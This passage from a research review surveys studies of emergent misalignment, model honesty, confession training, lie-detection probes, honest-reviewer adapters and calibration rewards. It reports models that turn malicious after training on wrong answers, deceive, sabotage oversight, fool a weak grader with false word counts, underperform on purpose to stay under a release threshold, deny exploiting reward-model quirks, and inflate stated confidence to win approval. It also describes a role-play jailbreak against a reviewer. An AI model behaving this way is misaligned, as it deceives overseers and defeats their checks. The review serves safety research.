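Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using generated questions and answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on subtly or obviously wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, but training it on correct answers did not. When one model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

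Their explanation is that a model learns many characters during pretraining, some of which are more likely than others to give bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those characters because that helps the model fit the data, and the model then shows their other habits too.

To test this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and picked out ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. When reasoning models were rewarded for wrong answers, their written reasoning sometimes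 included references to a character, such as a "bad boy persona".

That is good evidence that characters are involved, but the new character isn't simply the opposite of the old one. Several of the other nine features had to do with sarcasm, satire or fiction. Values can also get worse while factual accuracy holds up. Strengthening the toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts without making more factual errors, though strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. In a separate experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet models trained this way deceived more, hallucinated more and sabotaged oversight more, so a loss of honesty can fail to show up on a standard test of values.

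The change was also easy to reverse. Retraining on about 120 examples of secure code cut the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1% in the model trained on insecure code, and 200 examples removed them. Retraining on a similar amount of correct health advice cut the rate to 0.5%, although that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to their original level by the end of retraining. This recovery counts against the idea that a bad character is permanent once it appears, but it doesn't directly refute Nardo's conjecture, which was about conversations rather than further training.

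### False facts alone can start it

Bad medical advice is both harmful and false, so training a model on it can't show which property changes the model's character. Wrong answers to trivia questions are a cleaner test. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong trivia answers. They gave the models 320 provocative prompts, collected ten answers to each, and had a judge model score the most harmful of the ten. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71. Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code raised it only to 0.39.

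Those scores show that purely factual errors in the training data can produce a model that gives dangerous advice and repeats vicious stereotypes. They describe each model at its worst, so an ordinary user would see less harm. They also don't prove that false facts corrupt a model more than insecure code does, because the models trained on code often replied with irrelevant code, which counts as harmless.

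In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) think that fine-tuning on wrong answers causes broader misalignment because it trains a model to say things it doesn't believe. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. When these models answered freely, they gave wrong answers like those in their training data, but when they chose between written options, their probabilities still favoured the truth.

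Wrongness and disbelief rise together in that experiment, so a second experiment was designed to separate them. It took twelve recent news facts that the model strongly believed and taught the model the opposite of each in two ways. One set of training examples came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The other set described a world in which the falsehood was true, and it caused less misalignment for eleven of the twelve facts. With the first set, the more strongly the model still believed the truth after training, the more misaligned it was (a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions).

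The explanation fits these results well but isn't proven. The two sets of examples differ in wording as well as in their effect on belief, and one fact, about Pluto, caused more misalignment than the model's remaining belief would predict. Wang and colleagues also found the opposite trend, with subtle errors doing slightly more damage than obvious ones. This may be partly because their grader set aside absurd answers, which obvious errors produce more often.

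A forecaster that learns from a swapped weather archive reports 1 − q and is otherwise harmless. A language model usually knows a good deal before fine-tuning, so if the explanation is right, training it on swapped facts trains it to lie, and the lying spreads beyond those facts. An error in an epistemic objective can then become an error in values. Screening the data for harmful content would not help much, since a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of each false-fact dataset that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues built from the news.

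### Lying under pressure

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured honesty directly in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, whereas none of the harmfulness scores do. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on correct or wrong material and scored its honesty out of 100 on MASK, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues built to catch lies told under pressure.

| Training material | MASK test | After correct version | After wrong version |
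| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Stating known facts | 56.9 | 34.3 |
| Medicine | Stating known facts | 55.1 | 38.0 |
| Code | Refusing to spread disinformation | 71.2 | 36.8 |

So the damage extends to honesty, at least in a small model, but less consistently than the table suggests. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics had the opposite effect on the disinformation test. On a second benchmark, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning, fine-tuning on badly wrong medical advice raised the deception rate to 34.5%, compared with 22.2% after correct advice. But the rate after fine-tuning on the worst insecure code was 26.8%, almost the same as the 26.9% before any fine-tuning.

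Small amounts of bad data gave mixed results too. When 1% of an ordinary training set consisted of bad medical answers, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by 25% and Llama's by 8%. Yet with 5% bad answers, Llama scored better on the second benchmark than with none. Hu and colleagues also simulated an assistant that learns from its own conversations and found that it became markedly less honest when a tenth of its users were biased.

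These scores have no common scale, so they can't show whether honesty suffers more than values do. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues come closest to providing one. They measured how far their models had moved along eight internal directions, each representing a trait. The models moved furthest toward dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism, ahead of evil. This suggests that honesty may suffer more, but the models had been trained on false statements, which targeted honesty most directly.

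### Whether an inverted model describes itself honestly

If a model turned malicious but stayed honest, its developers could find out by asking it. Vaugrante and colleagues had their models rate themselves on traits such as harmfulness and honesty. They asked in four ways, including one in which the model indicated its choice by answering an unrelated question in one of two languages. Across 15 models, the self-assessments tracked measured harmfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.79. They then retrained the misaligned models on correct answers or secure code.

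| | Trivia: harmfulness | Trivia: self-assessment | Code: harmfulness | Code: self-assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After bad data | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After retraining | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The trivia columns should worry anyone who plans to rely on self-reports, because retraining brought the models most of the way back to describing themselves as harmless, while their worst answers remained six times as harmful as at the start. Most of that gap came from the two smaller models. In the largest one, harmfulness fell to 0.18.

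The pattern also depends on what the bad data was about. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. They showed each model descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more. They also counted how many of 350 questions each model answered harmfully at least once in ten tries.

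| Bad material | Identified as misaligned | Questions with a harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial, medical and extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

They call the models in the top row coherent personas and the other three inverted personas. A monitor that relied on this question would catch the first group but pass the model with the highest rate of harmful answers as safe. The results for Llama 3.1 70B split the same way, though less cleanly. The split also counts against the idea that traits flip together, because three of the six models still described themselves as good assistants even though their behavior had become harmful.

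The coherent models that call themselves bad are not necessarily being honest. A villain in a story often announces that it is a villain, and a model that continues such a story will produce the announcement whether or not it knows anything about its own behaviour. Weckauff and colleagues make this point themselves, and Vaugrante and colleagues allow that their models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without any introspection.

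Another of the Qwen experiments makes the theatrical reading more plausible. Each model saw one of its own answers next to an invented answer of the opposite kind, harmful or harmless, and had to pick the one it was more likely to write. The three coherent models picked their own answer 88–99% of the time when it was harmful, but did no better than chance, and sometimes worse, when it was harmless. The model trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless and only 14% when it was harmful. A model that recognised its own work would do well on both. These models seem instead to pick whichever answer suits the role they are playing. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model may write a harmless answer once and still be more likely to write a harmful one.

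It is just as hard to say whether the inverted models are lying. A model that denies being harmful is lying only if it believes it is harmful. In a preliminary look at the activations, the direction that tracked harmful behaviour was almost perpendicular to the one for self-assessment. The fine-tuning may have changed the models' behaviour without much changing their beliefs about themselves, in which case the denials are mistakes. A more informative experiment would give a model a villainous character but keep its behaviour harmless on one topic, then ask it about that topic. An honest model would report the exception, while one that was playing a part would probably claim to be harmful there too.

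### What happens inside a model told to lie

Even if a dishonest character controls what a model says, the truth may still be readable from its activations. Most of the evidence on this comes from models that follow an instruction to deceive, which is a milder change than a new character. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements true or false, and told them to be honest, to be deceptive, or neither. These are some of the shares of correct answers:

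| Model | Plain statements, neutral | Plain statements, deceptive | Negated statements, neutral | Negated statements, deceptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 10% | 94% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 16% | 96% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98% | 60% | 98% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 92% | 91% | 61% |

Instructing a model to lie is therefore a poor approximation of a label flip. Reversing the small Llama model's answers recovers the truth for 90% of plain statements but only 68% of negated ones. The larger Llama model told the truth more often than not despite being instructed to lie, so reversing its answers would make them less accurate.

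Long and colleagues then examined activations in the small Llama and Gemma models. Simple probes could predict the model's answer under all three instructions, most accurately around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Honest and neutral instructions produced similar activations, while those under deceptive instructions were clearly different. In Llama, the sharpest shifts came at layers 10 to 15. The researchers conclude that the model keeps the facts and reverses its answer at a late stage.

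The probes can't establish that by themselves, because they learned to predict the model's answer rather than the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) explains how easily the two are confused. In the study, a model learns a secret number, 0 or 1, and is supposed to tell it to an ally but give a rival the wrong one. With the ally, the truth and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only to those conversations could be tracking either.

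Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it deceived the rival every time. A probe fitted to conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, almost a perfect reversal. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the truth was still detectable, and the first probe's reversal wasn't evidence that the model had hidden it. In another test, two probes that were both perfect on honest answers scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same dishonest ones. Setting the direction of a lie detector therefore requires known lies as well as honest examples.

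The game was an easy case because the prompt states the secret number, so the probe may only be reading a stored copy. When the models had to work the number out, none deceived reliably enough for a proper test. Changing a model's character by fine-tuning may also affect its activations more deeply than an instruction does. In the models that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained on false answers, a truth probe became worse at distinguishing those answers from the truth as they became more wrong, even though the multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the truth.

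### The missing measurement of calibration

No published study appears to have measured the calibration of an emergently misaligned model, though calibration is half of what epistemic objectives are meant to secure. The rise in the internal direction for overconfidence may indicate poorer calibration, but it doesn't measure how often the model is right when it is 90% sure. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) measured the probabilities that misaligned models assign to aligned and misaligned text, and how uncertain they are about each next token, but it didn't check that confidence against the facts.

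Any such study would need a careful baseline, because ordinary assistant training harms calibration. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, this error rose from 0.017 before assistant training to 0.264 after it, and it rose almost as much in Llama-3.1-8B. A study that compared a misaligned assistant with a raw model would wrongly attribute this damage to the bad character.

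The measurement would take little effort and could distinguish kinds of failure. If a misaligned model answers yes-or-no questions with 90% confidence but is right only 10% of the time, its reports are reversed and a reader can flip them. If it is right 60% of the time, it is overconfident, and a reader should trust it less but not flip its answers. Researchers would have to take the probabilities both from what the model says and from its choices between written options, because the Qwen models trained on false answers gave wrong answers in their own words but still preferred the right ones on a list.

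## How honesty and calibration rewards hold up under training pressure

The fifth premise in the case for epistemic objectives is that telling the truth takes less effort than sustaining a lie. Reinforcement learning is a hard test of this premise because it strengthens whatever earns reward, including tricks nobody intended. If false reports earn more than true ones, training on an honesty reward will produce false reports, even if the reward's sign is never flipped.

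### A reward for owning up

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes two outputs. The first is the ordinary answer, which is rewarded for correctness, style, safety and many other qualities. The second, prompted by a system message, is a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any doubts or judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and receive a second one for admitting it.

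Barak and colleagues use expected rewards to explain why admitting it should win. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that a genuine attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training will favour the trick. For the confession, let h be the chance that the grader accepts an honest admission and d the chance that it accepts a false denial. Honesty earns more whenever

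h > d

If the grader is just as easy to fool about confessions, d is 50%, and honesty still earns more reward as long as the grader accepts more than half of honest admissions. Barak and colleagues expect it to accept most of them. A model that cheated on purpose can point to where it did so, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

The argument therefore needs only a gap between h and d, so it holds even if the grader is quite poor. As with a proper score, honesty also still earns more reward on average if a bug reverses a random share of the grader's verdicts, as long as that share is below half. Above half, the ease of telling the truth becomes a disadvantage, because a reversed grader most reliably punishes the admissions that are easiest to verify.

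Even when the gap is positive on average, it can be negative for one kind of fault the grader doesn't recognise, like the timing fault the engineer usually missed. A model that learned to predict the grader's verdicts would then deny that fault and confess to the rest. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that training with a lie detector reduced deception under similar conditions, when the detector caught most lies and a strong KL penalty kept the model near its starting point.

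In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI's model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI describes it, this is a share of all answers, so it doesn't show how often the model failed to confess after breaking an instruction. If the model had broken instructions in a fifth of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those. OpenAI attributes most of these failures to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed.

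### One weak judge for two outputs

OpenAI also knowingly trained a model against a weak judge. The tasks specified the number of words in each sentence, for example by asking for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge often accepted the false count.

The same weak judge scored the confessions. At the start of training, it caught about half the answers that broke the word limits, and this share fell as the model learned the trick. Over the same period, the share of all limit-breaking answers that the model confessed to rose to nearly 100%. The judge's scores had trained the model both to break the limits undetected and to admit it. The inequality predicts this result when a miscounted sentence is hard to spot but easy to check once someone points it out.

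This experiment is the closest thing to a direct comparison of an epistemic target with another target under equal pressure, but the other target wasn't a value. It compares doing a task with reporting whether one has done it. The reports were also unusually easy to check, because whether a sentence has 12 words is a matter of fact. The judge would have much more trouble checking a confession that a summary was slightly unfair.

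The experiment also lacks a control run in which the model trains on the same word-count tasks and writes confessions that earn no reward, so it is unclear how much of the rise in confession accuracy came from the confession reward. Boaz Barak, one of the method's developers, expected accuracy to stay flat in such a run. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought it might rise anyway, because in unpublished coding experiments, models that learned to cheat had not become more likely to hide it when asked.

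### Whether there was any dishonesty to remove

Marks's broader objection to the main results was that the tests tempted the model to misbehave in its answer but gave it no clear reason to lie about that afterwards. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the new training. OpenAI's review of the trained model's bad confessions found none that left something out on purpose. Gabe Wu, another of the developers, then ran the same review on the model from before the new training and found none there either, so these results can't show that the training reduces deliberate lying.

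An experiment by Li and colleagues supports the objection. They trained a model to give wrong answers half the time and to admit it when asked, and it then revealed hidden goals more often in other tests. When they trained it only on the honest admissions, the benefit almost disappeared. The model already made such admissions every time, so it had nothing to learn from them.

Marks first suspected that OpenAI's model had only learned what its grader scored highly. Wu and Barak replied that the tests were unlike the training tasks and used a different judge, which checked whether the confession mentioned one specific misdeed. Marks accepted this and settled instead on the explanation that training had made the confessions more thorough. Wu thought that might be right, and said the grader seemed to give longer confessions higher scores. On some tests the trained model also confessed slightly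 more often to things it hadn't done, which a habit of listing more faults would explain. But Wu didn't rule out a gain in honesty, and argued that trying harder to find the truth comes close to being more honest.

The comparison Barak and colleagues published in January 2026 fits the thoroughness explanation at least as well. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say outright that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure.

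Results got worse on one test, in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its release and so had a reason to fail on purpose. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues regard these as borderline cases, but an overseer who learned about the wrong answers and not the motive would have missed the more important fact. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may confess honestly to whatever it is asked about without mentioning faults that nobody thought to ask about.

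### Channels reserved for honesty

Marks's group at Anthropic fine-tuned a model to report its own deception honestly in ordinary chat, then measured honesty in five unfamiliar settings. Three of these used models that had been trained to lie about particular facts. Average honesty rose from 27% to 52%, although the new training did not cover those facts. Honesty training can therefore improve honesty in situations it didn't cover, but in these tests nearly half the answers were still dishonest.

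The group then tried to train the model to always tell the truth inside a block of text marked off by special tags. In some versions the text in the block had its own style, and in others the group trained the model to lie outside the block in reply to the same questions. None of these versions worked better than training the model to be more honest in general and adding the tags afterwards. The model told the same lies inside the block as outside it, even though training had never rewarded lying inside it.

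This fits poorly with the theory behind confessions, which relies on a separate reward to keep the confession honest. Barak thinks OpenAI's results support the theory, and wants to test it with much more computing power. Marks also expects some version of confessions to work eventually, since models often reveal plans in their written reasoning that they conceal in their answers.

Tests on models trained to lie are weakened by the possibility that the models believe their false statements. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) argues that many such models fail this requirement. It surveyed seven families of them and, for most, found only limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Some of the gain from 27% to 52% could therefore come from models that were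 mistaken, not lying, and returned to accurate answers.

Honesty data can also have flipped labels. Anthropic's researchers found that a file they had shared as honesty training data consisted entirely of dishonest responses. After checking, they believe they linked the wrong file but used the right one in their experiments. Anyone who trained on the shared file would have rewarded dishonest responses as if they were honest, but could have noticed the error by reading a few lines.

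The damage from such a mistake may vary widely. The forum post *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* compared training on true labels with training on false ones, for tasks such as guessing an author's gender. Both kinds of training changed the model's answers to unrelated questions about Chinese censorship in the same way. That differs from the experiments in which training on false trivia answers made models malicious. The model may not firmly believe its guesses about an author's gender, in which case false labels would teach it less about lying.

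### An honest reviewer in separate weights

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) separates the weights as well as the rewards. It trains an "honest persona" into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The main model answers with the adapter off, so the persona cannot influence the answer. Developers then switch the adapter on, and the persona writes a review of the answer that ends in PASS or FAIL.

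A persona trained on an outsider's reviews might learn only to imitate the outsider. To prevent this, Dietz and colleagues used a neutral version of each task and a version that encouraged misbehaviour, for example by telling the model not to upset the author of a weak essay. They told the reviewer that wrote the training examples which version had produced each response, so its reviews contained facts that nobody could get from the response alone.

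They tested the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Other researchers had trained the model to exploit invented quirks of a reward model, such as higher scores for putting country populations in brackets, and to deny doing so.

| Reviewer | Exploiting responses caught | Clean responses passed | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| An ordinary Llama model | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
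| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

In the paper's summary, the 96% is an average over both kinds of response, while the nearly 0% it is contrasted with covers only the exploiting ones. Averaged over both kinds, the persona's 96.0% is still well above the 50% for the model itself and the 72.2% for an outside reader. The persona's reviews also often named the invented quirks. Its own training examples never mentioned them, so it must have drawn on what the main model had learned. A version whose training left out reward hacking and related topics did equally well overall.

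The persona was very bad at spotting made-up statistics unless it had trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without detecting that it is false, in which case even an honest review can't report it. The persona could also be corrupted by an automated attacker targeting the review itself, which succeeded after about four attempts on average, mostly with role-play about hypnosis. Adding the sentence "I note I am being jailbroken" to the review instructions protected one model through 50 further attempts, but didn't help another.

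The experiment did not put the persona under training pressure. The main model had learned to deny its behaviour before the persona existed, and nobody later rewarded it for fooling the persona. The experiment is evidence that honest reports can be recovered from a model trained to conceal something, but it does not show whether they would remain recoverable if developers went on to train the model against the persona.

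Training a model to report on itself can also produce confident falsehoods. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested an earlier method that trains one reporting adapter on many models with known hidden behaviours and applies it to new ones. On seven new models with hidden behaviours, its success ranged from nearly perfect to zero. Where it failed completely, it described a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. The paper's alternative trains a new adapter for each model from that model's own fine-tuning data. It detected all seven behaviours and made about half as many false reports. Rewarding confession is therefore a poor substitute for rewarding accuracy, since an adapter can earn the reward by confessing to the wrong thing.

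### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Grading a confession requires a judge, but when developers know the right answers, they can score a model's stated confidence directly. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wild guess scores at least as high as admitting ignorance. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when this kind of training teaches small models to make claims they cannot support, and offers a check that developers can run before training.

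Damani and colleagues added a Brier term to the reward. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the model's stated confidence, the model earns

c − (p − c)²

For an answer with probability q of being correct, the expected reward simplifies to

q² − (p − q)²

The model maximizes its expected reward by reporting p = q. The expected reward is then q², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. The theorem therefore shows that the calibration term does not reduce accuracy.

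The theorem extends to other proper scores only if they are bounded. A model could get a perfect calibration score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. Under the Brier version, this earns 0, which is no more than an honest answer earns on average. With a log score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the deliberately wrong answer earns more. This remains true until the model has an answer with about a 65% chance of being correct. The result also depends on the weight given to correctness. If a correct answer earned only half a point, the Brier version would favour a deliberately wrong answer over any answer with less than a 50% chance of being correct.

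The same formula shows what a sign error in each term would do, assuming the model can always find an answer that is certainly wrong.

| Sign flipped | Best answer | Best stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | The one most likely to be correct | The true probability |
| Correctness only | One that is certainly wrong | 0% |
| Brier term only | The likeliest one if its chance exceeds 50%, otherwise any answer | 0% if the chance exceeds 50%, otherwise 100% |
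| Both | One that is certainly wrong | 100% |

If only the correctness term flips, the model gives useless answers and labels them as useless. If only the Brier term flips, its answers to easy questions stay correct but carry a confidence of 0. On hard questions it claims certainty, and every answer then gets the same reward, so training no longer favors correct answers. Flipping both terms is most dangerous because the reader gets a wrong answer with full confidence. An intact calibration term would therefore limit the harm from a reversed task reward.

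Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the answer would often be uncertain. They also tested the trained models on six other question sets.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
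| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions the calibration reward worked as the theorem predicts, and accuracy fell by less than one point. The model's confidence also helped separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.50 under the correctness reward alone. On unfamiliar questions its confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. That error is much smaller than the other two models', but still too large for anyone deciding whether to act on an answer.

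### Five proper scores, five forecasters

All strictly proper scores have the same optimal report, but training stops long before a model gives that report on every question. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B with five different scores on 7,076 questions about news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election, and tested it on 965 others. Two of the scores come from the beta family, which lets designers choose which decision thresholds get the most weight.

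| Training score | Mean squared error | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta, weight on low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta, weight near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| Untrained model | 0.186 | 0.110 |

For comparison, forecasting 28.5% for every event, the rate at which the test events happened, would have given a mean squared error of 0.204. All five scores improved the forecasts, as expected from the theory. The score that puts most of its weight near 50% hardly improved calibration, probably because it only lightly penalizes mistakes near 0% or 100%, where many of the forecasts were. The log score did well partly because the researchers kept every forecast between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limited how large its penalties could get.

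The main comparison used one training run for each score. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs, the small differences in overall performance were not stable. The safer conclusion is that several proper scores work and that a badly placed weight can lose most of the benefit. The weight would also matter if the sign were accidentally flipped, because the score weighted towards low probabilities would then make a forecaster report 0 for every belief above 20%, instead of above 50%.

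Turtel and colleagues deliberately left out the KL penalty, which would have made the model trade forecast accuracy against staying close to its earlier version. With that penalty, honest reporting would no longer have been optimal.

### What a second incentive does to a proper score

Other incentives are harder to leave out. People may prefer confident answers, and an agent may get more done when it sounds confident. As before, adding a bonus of λp to the Brier score raises the best report from q to q + λ/2, capped at 100%. With λ = 0.2, a forecaster that believes an event is 98% likely therefore reports 100%.

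The log score holds up better near certainty. Its best report p satisfies p − q = λp(1 − p), so the same bonus moves 98% only to about 98.3%. No bonus of this kind could move it to 100%, because the penalty for a false claim of certainty is unlimited. That unlimited penalty protects the log score here but ruins it when the score's sign flips, so a designer cannot pick the sturdier score without knowing which failure to expect.

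Sahoo tested for this kind of damage by rewarding an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model for flattery. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost 1 for contradicting it, and could earn up to half a point more for confident language. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, its calibration error was 0.097 before training and 0.103 afterwards, compared with 0.099 for a second copy trained on correct trivia answers. The change of 0.006 is well within what chance would produce (p = 0.38), although the paper's title refers to "calibration collapse".

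This result does not prove that calibration is robust. Sahoo notes that the model resisted the training, which was short. The study also measured confidence by the probabilities the model gave to the four options, while the reward depended on what the model wrote. A model could learn to sound certain while those probabilities barely changed, just as the models trained on false answers still favored true answers when choosing from a list.

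### The credibility trilemma

The bonus becomes harder to remove when stated confidence decides what an agent is allowed to do. For example, a coding agent might need to state at least 90% confidence to get each change approved, when the most useful change available has a 70% chance of working. The agent can report 70% and be refused, claim 90% and be approved, or propose a smaller change that it is more confident in. It cannot be as helpful as possible, perfectly calibrated and always free to act at the same time, which Lovén and colleagues call a trilemma.

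The proof is short, and most of the work lies in the assumptions:

- The agent knows its own chance of success and the overseer does not.
- The overseer fixes the approval rule in advance.
- For some tasks, the most useful action has a chance of success below the threshold. An agent good enough to clear the bar honestly every time faces no trilemma.
- Calibration means that each report equals the true probability for that task. An agent that always stated its average success rate, like the forecaster who announces 30% every morning, could escape the trilemma if that average cleared the bar.

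The model also treats each decision as a single event, so it leaves out the reputation an agent might lose by exaggerating repeatedly. In Lovén and colleagues' tests, language models exaggerated as predicted, but the researchers generated several outputs and kept the one with the highest reward. This imitates training pressure without changing the language models themselves.

An overseer who expects exaggeration can sometimes still make the right decisions. Suppose only tasks with at least a 70% chance of success deserve approval, and approval is worth 0.04 to the agent on the scale of the Brier score. The overseer should then approve only tasks reported at 90% or higher. An agent that believes the chance is 70% expects to lose 0.2², or 0.04, by reporting 90%, which approval just offsets. An agent that believes the chance is lower would lose more than it gains, so it won't report 90%. The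 overseer therefore approves exactly the right tasks, even though the reports are often false. This method requires knowing how much approval is worth to the agent, and it fails when that value exceeds 0.09. Some agents with less than a 70% chance would then report 100%, and the overseer can't set a higher threshold to exclude them.

Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions. The first sends difficult tasks to a more capable decision-maker and relies on outside enforcement to keep the agent's reports honest. The second resembles confession training, in that a separate critic states the confidence and is rewarded only for calibration. Because the critic gains nothing from approval, reporting honestly is again its best option, but the agent gives up some freedom to act.

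This works in theory because the critic has all of the agent's information and none of its incentives. Real systems struggle to meet both conditions. OpenAI's confessions come from the same weights as the answers, so they have access to the same information. But in Anthropic's experiments, the assistant's lies carried over into a channel that shared its weights. A critic with separate weights may have less information, and small errors then matter more than its score suggests. Suppose chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the critic overstates each one by two percentage points. Its average Brier penalty rises by only 0.0004, but the overseer wrongly approves one task in fifty.
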